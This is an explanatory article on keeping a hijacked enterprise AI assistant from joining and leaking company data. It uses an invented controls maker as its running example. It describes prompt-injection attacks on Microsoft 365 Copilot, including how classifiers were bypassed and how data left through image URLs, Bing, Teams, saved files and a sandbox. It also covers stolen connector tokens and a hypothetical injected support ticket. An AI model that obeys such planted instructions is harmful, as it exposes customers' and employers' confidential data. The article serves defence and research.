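# Separating Enterprise Data So That a Compromised AI Assistant Cannot Join or Disclose It

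## What is a compromised enterprise assistant, and what can it put together?

An enterprise AI assistant is a language model that a company has connected to its own data and tools so that staff can ask it questions and give it tasks. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot and the business editions of ChatGPT. When an employee types a request, software around the model searches the company's mail, files, tickets and customer records, and the model writes an answer from the results. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a briefing for a client call that the assistant assembles from chat messages about the account, emails with the client, notes of the last call and recent support tickets.

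An enterprise assistant is compromised when an attacker can steer it, holds its credentials, or controls its host machine. An attacker who steals a database gets existing records, but one who controls an assistant can also get facts that nobody in the company ever wrote down, because the assistant's ordinary work is to combine separate records. One defence is to store people's identities, what they wrote, and the links between the two separately, so that no single credential opens all three stores. How much this helps depends on how the assistant gets its data and what the attacker has taken over.

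### How company data reaches the model

A language model can use company data only once that data is in its context window, the text it can take into account while it produces an answer. Connectors bring the data in. A connector is a software link, with its own permissions, that gives the assistant access to one company system, so a firm that wants its assistant to use mail, shared files, tickets and customer records sets up four. According to OpenAI's help page *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, administrators control which apps are available, and staff sign in to each app that requires it. ChatGPT may then draw on the connected sources even when the user has not asked for them by name.

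According to Microsoft, when a user types a prompt into Word or another application, Copilot searches the company's data through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to mail, chats and documents in Microsoft 365, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Microsoft calls this step grounding. Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the response to the application. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) describes a typical prompt of this kind as a single run of text containing a standing instruction from the company, then the user's question, then excerpts from the documents.

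Newer assistants repeat this loop many times before they answer, with the model choosing each action after it receives the result of the last. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, points out that a highly autonomous agent chooses which sources to join and retrieves more than it returns, and that no human inspects each action. By the time the assistant answers, the context window can hold passages from every connected system, although the employee sees only one paragraph.

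### Why an assistant holds so many permissions

NIST, the US standards institute, states in its *least privilege* glossary entry that a system should restrict users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access that their assigned tasks require. This principle is easy to apply to a payroll program, which has one task, but hard to apply to an assistant, whose task is whatever the employee asks next, because nobody can say in advance what minimum access it will need.

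An enterprise assistant can usually reach everything that any of its connectors can reach. Das (2026) concludes in *A Compromised AI Server Must Not Become a Map of the Enterprise* that an attacker who compromises the assistant's process gains all of that access. Microsoft similarly warns operators that an agent's connections to mail, documents, tickets and source code may each seem harmless when reviewed alone, but together they let the agent match up data between systems and do things that nobody approved as a whole. The access also tends to grow. For example, a team might give the agent a read-only role, later expand its job to fixing what it finds, and grant it broad write access without reviewing the design again.

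How much data an assistant can combine depends on whose identity it uses. Microsoft and OpenAI both say that their products retrieve only what the signed-in user may already see, which is little for a clerk and a great deal for a vice-president. If a company instead gives the assistant its own identity, with enough access to serve everybody, it can combine data from across the whole staff. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it needs only that of the person asking. The guidance recommends using agentic systems only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Reading customer records and engineering reports falls outside that advice, but companies buy assistants largely for that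 purpose.

### The example company and its question

Tarnbrook Controls, an invented company, makes temperature controllers for cold-storage warehouses. It has 2,000 customers and treats 40 of them as major accounts. Its support desk has 12,000 tickets. Its engineers have confirmed 6 defects that the company has not announced. Staff use an assistant connected to mail, shared files, the customer database, the ticket system and the engineering tracker, which holds the defect reports.

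Identity data shows who a person, customer or account is. At Tarnbrook, it consists of the customers' names, their contacts, and the flag that marks 40 of them as major accounts. Content data is what somebody wrote or recorded, such as the text of a ticket or a defect report. Relationship data shows which identity belongs with which content, or who has dealings with whom. The clearest example is the customer number on a ticket. Ordinary business software does not separate these kinds of data. A single ticket on an employee's screen shows the customer's name, the complaint, and the number that links them.

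Joining means combining records about the same person, customer or matter from two or more stores. Vendors sell this as a feature. Microsoft, for example, says Copilot maps the data and relationships in a user's calendar, mail, chats, documents and meetings.

Suppose someone asks Tarnbrook's assistant which major accounts are affected by an unannounced defect. The assistant gets the 40 account names from the customer database and the 6 defect reports, with their symptoms, from the engineering tracker. It then searches the 12,000 tickets for complaints that match the symptoms and keeps those whose customer number belongs to one of the 40 accounts. The result is a table of 40 accounts by 6 defects, with some of its 240 cells filled in. No file at Tarnbrook contains that table.

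A language model differs from a database query in the middle step, the matching. An ordinary query joins two tables on a shared key, such as a customer number. A model can read and connect texts that have no shared key, such as a warehouse manager's complaint that the display reads minus 18 while the fish is thawing and an engineer's note about sensor drift.

Answering the question takes all three kinds of data. Without identity data, the grid has account numbers but doesn't show whom to call. Without content data, it has 40 names but no complaints. Without relationship data, the 12,000 complaints in the tickets can't be linked to customers. A competitor with the finished grid would know which of Tarnbrook's best customers to call and what to tell them. Tarnbrook's head of support needs the same grid to decide who gets replacement parts first, so the company cannot simply forbid the question.

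Das splits data the same way and uses nearly the same case, in which an attacker tells the assistant to join the top accounts to unreleased defects and send the report to an outside address. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that an individual can submit to the body that sets Internet standards. Its author is an independent inventor who links the ideas to a patent application, and the proposal offers no field evidence that the design works. Lahjouji and Colaco also describe the underlying risk, which they call compositional leakage. It occurs when several responses, each within policy, together disclose something that none of them discloses alone. They judge that step-by-step controls address this outcome least.

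### Three kinds of compromise

An attacker can hijack the assistant's instructions, steal its credentials, or take over the machine it runs on. These attacks differ in how much protection remains between the attacker and the data.

**Hijacked instructions.** Attackers usually hijack an assistant through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the assistant reads so that it follows the text as an instruction. This works because instructions and data reach the model in a single run of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the technology "inherently does not distinguish" between them, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with few rights tricks into using its greater rights on their behalf. An NCSC official quoted in ITPro's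 *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* thinks it very possible that nobody will ever completely fix prompt injection, as programmers can with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query.

At Tarnbrook, an attacker could file a support ticket with a request buried in the complaint to list the major accounts with unannounced defects and mail the list to a given address. The attacker has no password and cannot see the data directly, but gains the use of the assistant's normal tools, with the permissions of whichever employee's session opens the ticket. The request returns nothing in the session of a new recruit who cannot see the defect tracker, but it can succeed in the head of support's session. The attacker also needs a way to get the answer out, such as a message, file or web request. The model may refuse or a filter may notice the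 attack, but a company should not count on either.

**Stolen credentials.** A connector proves its right to use a system with a token or key, and anyone who copies the key can call the system directly, without going through the model. Filters on the assistant's prompts and answers therefore can't stop the thief. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an attacker operating under a trusted agent's identity bypasses the behavioural guardrails, and that theft is easier where an organisation never changes its keys, shares them among agents or protects them badly. With the key to Tarnbrook's ticket system, a thief can copy all 12,000 tickets. If the same key opens the customer database and the defect tracker, the thief can copy those too and join the data on their own computer, with any model and no time limit. The thief can reach only what the key permits, and only until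 it expires.

An attacker who steals an employee's logged-in chat session but no connector key is in a weaker position, because they can only act as the employee through the model. Defences against this attack can be judged in the same way as defences against hijacked instructions, except that the attacker sees the answers directly and doesn't need a way to send them out.

An intruder may **take over the host**, the machine that runs the assistant's software, whether it belongs to the company or to a vendor. The host's memory normally contains, in readable form, whatever the assistant is working on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list users' prompts, the company's stored documents and the keys to connected tools among the things such systems hold, and they regard this accumulation as what attracts attackers. An intruder on Tarnbrook's host can read the tickets and defect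 reports that the assistant has retrieved for every employee it is serving at that moment. The intruder can also steal the keys and rewrite prompts, and so can do everything a credential thief or a hijacker can. An intruder who waits also gets what the assistant retrieves later, such as the grid if the head of support asks for it on Thursday. The only data the intruder cannot get is data that never reaches the host and that its keys cannot fetch.

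### Joining and disclosing

A company facing these attackers can pursue two separate aims. It can limit which records the assistant, or anyone who controls it, is able to join, and it can limit which results they are able to disclose and to whom. Das states these aims as two rules, that access to data does not give authority to form every relationship between them, and that computing a result does not give authority to release it.

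Either limit can hold while the other fails. If Tarnbrook lets the assistant build the grid but stops it from sending anything outside the company, someone who hijacks the assistant gets nothing. Anyone who has taken over the host can still read the grid in memory, though. If Tarnbrook makes the join impossible but leaves outgoing mail open, a hijacked assistant could still send the 6 defect reports to a trade journalist, without customer names.

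Disclosure also covers more than the assistant's reply. Lahjouji and Colaco list an agent's queries, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents and its notes to memory as places where data can escape. If Tarnbrook's assistant runs a web search on a customer's name together with "sensor drift", it discloses that pairing to the search provider. Das also counts displaying data on a screen, or saving a copy that another program can read, as release. Memory is included because someone who queries the assistant later can retrieve a join stored there.

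Whether limits on joining or limits on disclosure matter more depends on the compromise. A check on outgoing messages directly constrains a hijacker. It does nothing about a thief who copies data with a connector key, because that copying never passes through the assistant, or about an intruder who reads the host's memory before any message exists. Against the thief and the intruder, the company has to rely on limits to joining, which hold only if the keys within the attacker's reach do not open every store. Those limits also make joining harder without ruling it out. Das concedes that a capable model may sometimes infer a relationship from indirect evidence, and support tickets contain plenty of it. For example, anyone in the trade can tell who wrote a complaint about the new freezer hall at a named port, whatever Tarnbrook has done with the customer number.

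## What have attacks on enterprise assistants reached so far?

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how far attackers can get through software connected to a company's mail, files and customer records. In one, a thief used stolen tokens to copy records from real companies. In the other three, security researchers hijacked Microsoft 365 Copilot in tests and reported the flaws to Microsoft, which fixed them. None of the published accounts describes an intruder reading an assistant's memory on its host machine, so they don't show how far an attacker could get that way.

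### Salesloft Drift: records copied with stolen tokens

Salesloft's Drift is a chat tool that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Like Tarnbrook's assistant, it reaches company systems through connectors that each hold a token, although it does not answer questions for staff. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. An attacker used stolen Drift tokens to enter those Salesforce systems from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat analysts. These were OAuth tokens, which an application receives when a customer approves its access to another system.

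The attacker queried Salesforce accounts, sales opportunities, users and cases (support tickets). The user records included names, job titles, email addresses and phone numbers. One query asked for up to 10,000 cases, and two batches of that size would retrieve every ticket in Tarnbrook's system. Accounts and users are identity data, and cases are content data. A case normally includes a reference to its account, so a single token gave the attacker access to everything needed to join the two.

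The token allowed its holder to export records directly from Salesforce without using a model, so the attacker did not need a hidden way to get the data out.

The theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the stolen Salesforce tokens on 20 August. On 26 August Google repeated Salesloft's assurance that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connector and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

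Separate tokens for mail and customer records gave a company little protection if Drift held both, since one theft could take the whole set. Narrow tokens did help, because the attacker could read only the mailboxes that customers had set up to work with Drift. Tarnbrook could go further by moving the customer numbers from the ticket system to a store whose key no outside vendor holds. A thief with the ticket token would then get 12,000 complaints but no list of who had sent them, though some senders could be recognised from the text.

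### Keys and passwords inside support tickets

Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker mainly wanted to collect credentials. After copying the Salesforce data, the attacker searched it for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a service companies use to store and analyse data. The support cases were therefore valuable partly because they could contain credentials for other systems.

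Secrets get into tickets when a customer pastes in a configuration file to help the support desk reproduce a fault, or when an engineer leaves a login for a colleague. Suppose a Tarnbrook support engineer writes the defect tracker's password in a ticket so that the night shift can check a symptom. Even if Tarnbrook gave the two systems separate keys, anyone who copies the tickets can also open the tracker. A permissions review would miss this because nobody granted the ticket system access to the tracker.

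Google advised affected companies to search their Salesforce records for cloud keys, passwords and company login addresses, run a tool that scans for secrets, and replace any credentials they found. Scanners find Amazon keys easily because the keys begin with a fixed sequence of letters. A password in the middle of a sentence is harder for a scanner to find, but a language model can pick it out, so a company has more reason to remove secrets from its tickets before connecting them to an assistant.

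### EchoLeak: taking what Copilot had retrieved

EchoLeak was a way to hijack Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email from outside the company. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes it on behalf of Aim Labs, the research team that found it. The attack was "zero-click" because the recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything. It took effect when the recipient later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. The researchers bypassed a Microsoft classifier that was meant to catch such emails.

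Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats. The attacker could take anything from those sources that was in the model's context window at the time, including earlier parts of the conversation. The researchers' test picked out one sensitive item and did not combine records from several stores, but an employee might already have asked Copilot to combine them. If Tarnbrook's head of support had built the grid of accounts and defects earlier in the same conversation, the attacker could have taken the finished grid, even if every store it drew on would now block a new join.

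The data left when the employee's browser loaded an image. A web address can contain text, so a request for an image on the attacker's server delivers that text too. Microsoft had tried to prevent this by removing outside links from Copilot's answers and letting the page load images only from approved domains. The researchers found a form of link that Microsoft did not remove, and found that SharePoint and Teams, both on the approved list, would fetch an outside address on request. The SharePoint route required the employee to accept an invitation to a site, but the Teams route required no action from them. The Teams route could carry only a little text at a time, but Tarnbrook's grid of 40 names and 240 yes-or-no cells would fit into one address.

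According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. *EchoLeak*, a later case study by Reddy and Gujral, calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" means that the target was a product in commercial use, not that a theft occurred.

Separate credentials for each store would not have limited EchoLeak, because Copilot retrieved everything under the employee's own sign-in and the attacker needed no credentials. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these attacks, had seen the same pattern in a dozen products. It arises whenever one system combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. Ravia proposes that an email from outside the organisation should not be able to draw on data from inside it. A company could enforce a version of this rule outside the model by having the store that links tickets to customers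 block any session that has read outside text. At Tarnbrook, however, nearly every ticket contains outside text, so a strict rule would block the head of support as well as an attacker.

### SearchLeak: choosing what Copilot searched for

*SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Copilot that searches company data. The attacker again hijacked the assistant's instructions, this time by putting instructions inside a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The employee had to click the link once.

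SearchLeak could reach the employee's mailbox, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive, and other business content that Copilot had indexed. The attacker's instructions started the search, so they could ask for anything the employee was allowed to see, whereas EchoLeak took what was already in the context window. Varonis gives salary information and acquisition plans as examples. It also points out that mailboxes contain one-time security codes and password-reset links, which an attacker could use to take over accounts elsewhere. The support cases in the Drift theft also held the means of entering other data stores.

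The data left through Bing's image search, which was on Copilot's list of approved domains and would fetch a picture from any outside address. As a second safeguard, Microsoft turned any web page code in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already sent the image request by then.

Microsoft's advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) lists the flaw as critical, already fixed and not exploited. Microsoft runs the service and is in the best position to know whether anyone exploited the flaw, but its customers cannot check. Varonis describes weaknesses of this sort as extremely difficult for security teams to detect, though it sells data protection and so has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Both companies agree that the flaw existed.

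Splitting identity, content and relationship data would not have stopped the theft that Varonis demonstrated. The researchers took the title of an email, which sits in one store and needs no join. The split could have limited a request for Tarnbrook's grid, but only if the store that links tickets to customers required more than the employee's sign-in, such as a colleague's approval. Otherwise, one click by the head of support would give the attacker access to every store she can read.

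The timing of Microsoft's safeguard also matters for any release gate, a check outside the assistant that decides whether its output may be sent anywhere. The gate has to finish before the first word reaches the browser, so staff wait longer for their answers.

### ReLeak: trusted services that carried data out

The researchers who found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks after it bought Aim Security in September 2025, published three more zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. As with EchoLeak, the attacker hijacked Copilot's instructions by email, and Microsoft's classifier failed to prevent it. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the flaws as proof that prompt injection can still turn an email into data theft. The team used AI agents to generate and test the malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft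 365 Copilot*.

The attacker could reach emails, documents, financial information and anything else that the employee's Microsoft 365 permissions covered. The three flaws differed in how the data got out:

- Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and Bing fetched that address.
- Copilot created a file with the data inside a link, and Microsoft's own background processing then visited the link. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, and the data could leave even after the employee had finished the chat.
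- Copilot ran program code that sent the data straight to an outside server. It runs such code in a sandbox, a closed environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocks outgoing network traffic. The researchers found ways round the block.

Cato knew of no customers affected by the attacks. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports only research, with no evidence of real attacks, although its headline refers to a "campaign". The researchers told Microsoft about the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the sandbox route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. An attacker who found the same flaws independently could therefore have used at least one for about three months after Microsoft learned of it.

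A gate that inspected only the text of Copilot's answers could have caught at most the first route. To cover the other two, it would also have to control saved files and the network connections of any code the assistant runs. The file route is also a problem for separate stores, because it leaves a copy of the data in an ordinary folder. If Copilot had put Tarnbrook's grid into a spreadsheet, the names, defects and links would now be together in one file that anybody with access to that folder could open.

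Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by 4 June, but by 20 August the Cato team had reported another route through Bing. EchoLeak had used Teams and SharePoint similarly a year earlier. After each fix closed one outlet, researchers found another service that Copilot or the browser trusted and that would contact an outside address. This is a good reason to limit what a hijacked assistant can retrieve and join, as well as where it can send the result. Limits on joining still work when an outlet remains undiscovered, but they don't protect a secret contained entirely in one email.

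### Reprompt and CoSnitch: the consumer Copilot

Varonis also found two flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, but these are not evidence about company systems. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes the earlier one, which let an attacker steal a user's personal data after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. However, Varonis says SearchLeak used the same technique to get instructions into the assistant. It says its researchers were surprised that this worked in the enterprise product, which was supposed to have additional guardrails.

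Microsoft's advisory of 18 August 2026 on CoSnitch identifies the affected product as "Copilot Web" and records no exploitation. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* (Blake, 2026) reports that the attack appears limited to Copilot Personal. Microsoft scored CoSnitch's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and SearchLeak's at 6.5, but these scores do not measure how much company data was within reach. Both flaws have the highest rating for loss of confidentiality. CoSnitch scores higher because Microsoft also rated it high for the ability to alter data and disrupt the service.

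TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch could reach Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar if the user had connected them, and that planted instructions could stay in the assistant's memory after a password change. Companies are also exposed when staff connect work accounts to a personal assistant. If a Tarnbrook salesman links his work mail to one to plan customer visits, it holds a token that Tarnbrook did not issue for its own assistant, and a flaw in the consumer product then exposes the customer names and complaints in his mailbox.

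## Why is permission to read each piece not permission to combine them?

When researchers hijacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, it fetched only material that the employee could already open, so the permission checks worked as designed. Tarnbrook has the same problem even without an attack. Its head of support may read the customer database, the tickets and the defect reports, because her job requires each of them. But nobody has decided who may see the grid of major accounts and unannounced defects, because administrators set permissions on existing records, and the grid doesn't exist until somebody asks for it.

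In the 1970s, database researchers began studying how someone can obtain forbidden information by asking only permitted questions. They came to treat this as two related problems, aggregation and inference.

### Aggregation

Much of the early work concerned multilevel databases, which hold data of different classifications in one system. Each item carries a label such as secret or top secret, and each user has a clearance that sets the highest label they may read. An aggregation problem arises when a collection of items needs a higher label than any single item in it. *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems*, a 1990s US government report by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, divides such cases into data association and cardinal aggregation.

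In data association, the sensitive information is the link between items of different kinds. An employer may let staff see a list of employees and a list of salaries, yet treat as sensitive which employee earns which salary. In cardinal aggregation, the sensitivity comes from the number of items of one kind. An intelligence agency can give out one entry from its telephone book without harm, but it classifies the whole book. A network operator can mention one failed circuit, but a list of every failed circuit may show an attacker that the network now depends on a single line.

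Tarnbrook has both problems. The customer number on a ticket is a data association because it ties a name to a complaint. The 12,000 tickets taken together are a cardinal aggregation. A competitor could learn little from one complaint about a drifting sensor, but could learn from the full set of tickets which products fail and how often, even if Tarnbrook had removed the customer numbers.

Ashby and colleagues describe a simple remedy for data association. The designer removes from both tables whatever connects the two kinds of item and puts it in a third table with the higher label. People with the lower clearance can still read the original tables. The third table is the forerunner of a mapping store, which is separately controlled and holds the links needed for a join.

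Researchers found no general remedy for cardinal aggregation. One proposal was to split the records into blocks. If a database holds 1,000 records and any 300 of them are harmless, the administrator can make ten blocks of 100 and let each user open three. A user whose work requires a record from a fourth block then can't do that work. Officials also had to set the threshold. A workshop summary in Burns's *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (1993) mentions rules for some army systems under which more than five records were secret and fewer were unclassified. Some people at the workshop objected that the facts a reader could work out from the records needed protecting, rather than the set of records itself.

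### Inference

An inference problem arises when someone can deduce a fact they may not read from facts they may. Denning, Akl and colleagues (1987), in *Views for Multilevel Database Security*, use a database of cargo flights as their example. One table gives the weight of each type of item, and another gives the quantity of each item on a flight. Suppose both are secret and the weight of the payload is top secret. A user with only a secret clearance can match the two tables on the item number and multiply:

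payload weight = weight per item × quantity

Anyone who can read that there are twenty crates of 300 kilograms each can calculate the 6,000-kilogram payload, so a top-secret label on the payload figure alone doesn't protect it. Denning and colleagues point out that this is true even if the database never stores the payload figure. The designer also has to label the crate count or the weight per crate top secret. Tarnbrook's grid is exposed through its inputs in the same way.

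People also reason from what they already know. Ashby and colleagues list common knowledge and specialised knowledge of the field among the things an adversary can use, and note that many researchers had left these out by assuming that the database held everything relevant. That assumption was unrealistic even when every user was a person at a terminal, and it is more so with a language model, which can supply general knowledge as well as match records. If a Tarnbrook defect report records only that a controller misreads below minus 25 degrees, a model can add that ice cream needs colder storage than most frozen food, which narrows the affected customers to a few.

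### What access rules leave undecided

Companies mostly control access by role or by attribute. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as support engineer, and assigns people to the role. Under attribute-based access control, software checks properties of the person, the data and the circumstances against a rule, so Tarnbrook could let support engineers open tickets from their own region during working hours. Attribute rules can be much narrower than roles, but both methods check each request separately. When the head of support requests the account list, the defect reports and each ticket, every request passes, and no rule covers the three results together.

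An administrator could make sure that no role grants access to both the customer database and the defect tracker. This works wherever nobody's job requires both. It fails for the head of support, who needs both, and for an assistant that serves her and everyone else under its own identity.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) wrote in *Secure Databases* that the difficulty arises because access control mechanisms have "no notion of a history of information already given out". Their model has a set of facts that the user knows and a set that the user is not permitted to know. Each answer adds to the first set, and the user has compromised the database once the two sets overlap, so whether an answer is safe depends on the answers before it.

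Their example is a database of nine political donors that returns only totals, each for the donors who share an attribute such as industry, party or region. Suppose the asker already knows that the first donor gave $60,000. The total for the sugar industry is $120,000 and covers donors 4, 5 and 6. The total for the north-east is $90,000 and covers donors 1, 4 and 5. Donors 4 and 5 appear in both, so subtracting one total from the other leaves the difference between donor 6 and donor 1:

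donor 6 = 120,000 − 90,000 + 60,000 = 90,000

The asker was allowed to see both totals, but together they disclose one donor's contribution. An asker who collects all twelve available totals can work out what every donor gave without knowing anything beforehand.

Dobkin and colleagues also proved that a database can resist this by limiting the overlap between queries and the number each user may make. For instance, if each total covers 100 records, no two totals share more than one record, and the asker starts with no knowledge, the asker needs at least 100 queries to work out a single value. An assistant can run 100 queries much faster than a clerk could, so a limit on overlap is of little use today without a limit on the number of queries.

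Everyday database tools don't keep count of what each user has already seen. A view, for example, is a predefined query that shows a user part of a table. Ashby and colleagues note that a user can assemble the whole table through many small requests, because a normal view keeps no such record. Administrators can look for this pattern in the logs afterwards, but a patient user avoids notice by gathering the data slowly.

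Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label over to anything computed from it, so that a policy can apply to the result as well as to the inputs. Lahjouji and Colaco find that it is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both compositional leakage and inference across a session.

### The same problem inside an assistant

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, restates the aggregation problem for systems in which one agent takes a request, others fetch data, and another writes the answer. Existing access control supplies a decision, allow or deny, for a given person or agent, a given resource and a given time. Suppose the agents read the resources d1, d2, and so on up to dj, and every one of those decisions was "allow". The system then combines them into a result:

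r = f(d1, d2, ..., dj)

The j decisions do not determine whether the person who asked may have r. In Tarnbrook's case, the resources are the account list, the defect reports and the tickets, f is the model's matching of complaints to symptoms, and r is the grid.

The question is harder for an assistant than it was for the cargo database. In the database, f was a multiplication, so the designer could see that the inputs revealed the payload weight and raise the label on one of them. Tallam observes that in an assistant, f is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has formally specified, and that the list of resources may be unknown at the start. Tarnbrook therefore can't check its data in advance, as Denning and colleagues could, to find every pair of harmless inputs that produces a sensitive result.

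Tallam argues that the problem would remain even if prompt injection were completely fixed. A Tarnbrook salesman with wide permissions might ask the assistant, in good faith, why an important customer seems unhappy, and the reply might reveal an unannounced defect. No one has attacked the system, but the salesman has learned something the company would have kept from him if anyone had asked whether he should know it.

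Tallam says a company must be able to state which combinations a person may have, and enforce this before the system returns the result, but calls the general problem unsolved. The paper suggests recording which resources contributed to a result, limiting particular combinations, and tracking how each result depends on earlier ones. To support tracking, Tallam cites a monitor that raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

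Tallam also cites an attack that breaks a legitimate request into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 enterprise scenarios. This result is limited evidence about joins because only one of the attack's four mechanisms pieced together identifying details. The others included copying data out silently and planting triggers for later.

### An experiment with split tables

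Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether dividing data among separate holders stops someone from joining it. Each holder was a language model with a table that no other holder had. One table might match customer numbers to names, another customer numbers to products bought, and a third products to medical conditions through insurance claims. The holders knew what kind of table the others had but not the contents. Someone who got all three tables could learn that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infer that he was probably worried about his heart.

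The 119 scenarios were balanced between joins that would expose something sensitive and harmless joins that a business might want. In one sensitive scenario, the attacker wanted to know who took company-funded flights to Honolulu. Its own notes matched employee numbers to flights. It asked one holder how each employee paid, a second for names and departments, and a third who approved the trip. Without a special defence, the attacker identified an employee in marketing, the company voucher she used and the manager who approved the trip.

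The attacker was also a language model, Qwen3-32B. To approximate an upper bound on leakage, the researchers gave it a correct plan showing which holder to ask for what, because an attacker that had to devise its own plan might fail before asking anything. The bound is only approximate because the attacker could still make mistakes in carrying out the plan, and a more capable model would make fewer.

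The researchers tried six defences, each on three different models acting as holders:

- **Plain reasoning.** The holder thinks step by step about the question, using only its own table.
- **Reasoning with a list.** The holder also knows which combination of facts is sensitive.
- **Reasoning with a list and history.** The holder also sees the asker's earlier questions.
- **Modelling the asker.** The holder first estimates what the asker already knows and is trying to find out. The paper calls this the theory-of-mind defence.
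- **Self-voting.** One holder's model votes several times on whether to answer, and a single vote against is enough to refuse.
- **Consensus.** The holders share the record of what the asker has asked and been told, then vote. Again, one vote against is enough.

In each cell of the table below, the left number is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed to get the answer, and the right number is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the asker succeeded. A good defence scores high on both.

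| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Reasoning with a list | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Reasoning with a list and history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Modelling the asker | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
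| Consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Plain reasoning did even worse than the figure of about a third suggests, because some models stopped harmful joins no more often than harmless ones. When Qwen3-32B held the tables, the attacker succeeded in 68.9% of sensitive scenarios, the same rate as for harmless requests. The two rates were also equal for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 65.9%. Many of the attacker's failures were therefore probably ordinary mistakes. GPT-5 stopped harmful joins more often than harmless ones, but the attacker still succeeded in about three out of ten sensitive scenarios.

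Telling the holders which combination was sensitive and what the asker had already requested made little difference to the two weaker models, Qwen and Gemini. It raised GPT-5's score from 70.5% to 92.1% with no loss on harmless requests. Models released since 2025 may do as well or better, so the low scores for Qwen and Gemini don't establish a limit on what models can detect.

Modelling the asker blocked 89% to 97% of the sensitive joins, but it also led the holders to treat some legitimate requests as suspicious. Success on harmless requests fell by about 12 points on Qwen, 13 on Gemini and 2 on GPT-5. Consensus blocked slightly fewer sensitive joins, 86% to 90%, and did not reduce success on harmless requests on any of the three models. Patil and colleagues also paired each harmless request with a sensitive one and counted how often a defence handled both correctly. The best result was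 61.8%, for consensus on Gemini.

Splitting the data gave little protection. The attacker simply asked each holder for its part, without breaking in or stealing a table. With the simplest defence and the two weaker models, the holders usually supplied it. Tarnbrook would be no safer with four stores and four keys if all four stores answered any request that carried the head of support's sign-in.

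### From model holders to real stores

Tarnbrook's stores would be ordinary databases that apply fixed rules, so the percentages don't apply to them. A database with no rule about combinations would answer every question from an authorised requester, which is worse than GPT-5 with plain reasoning. A database with a rule against releasing links to a session that has read defect reports would refuse every such request, however it was worded, including requests from the head of support.

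A fixed rule also covers only the combinations that somebody has written down. The stronger defences in the experiment likewise relied on prompts that told the holders in advance which combination was risky. Tarnbrook can easily name the grid of accounts and defects, but it is much less likely to have named every other sensitive result that a model could produce by connecting texts with no shared key.

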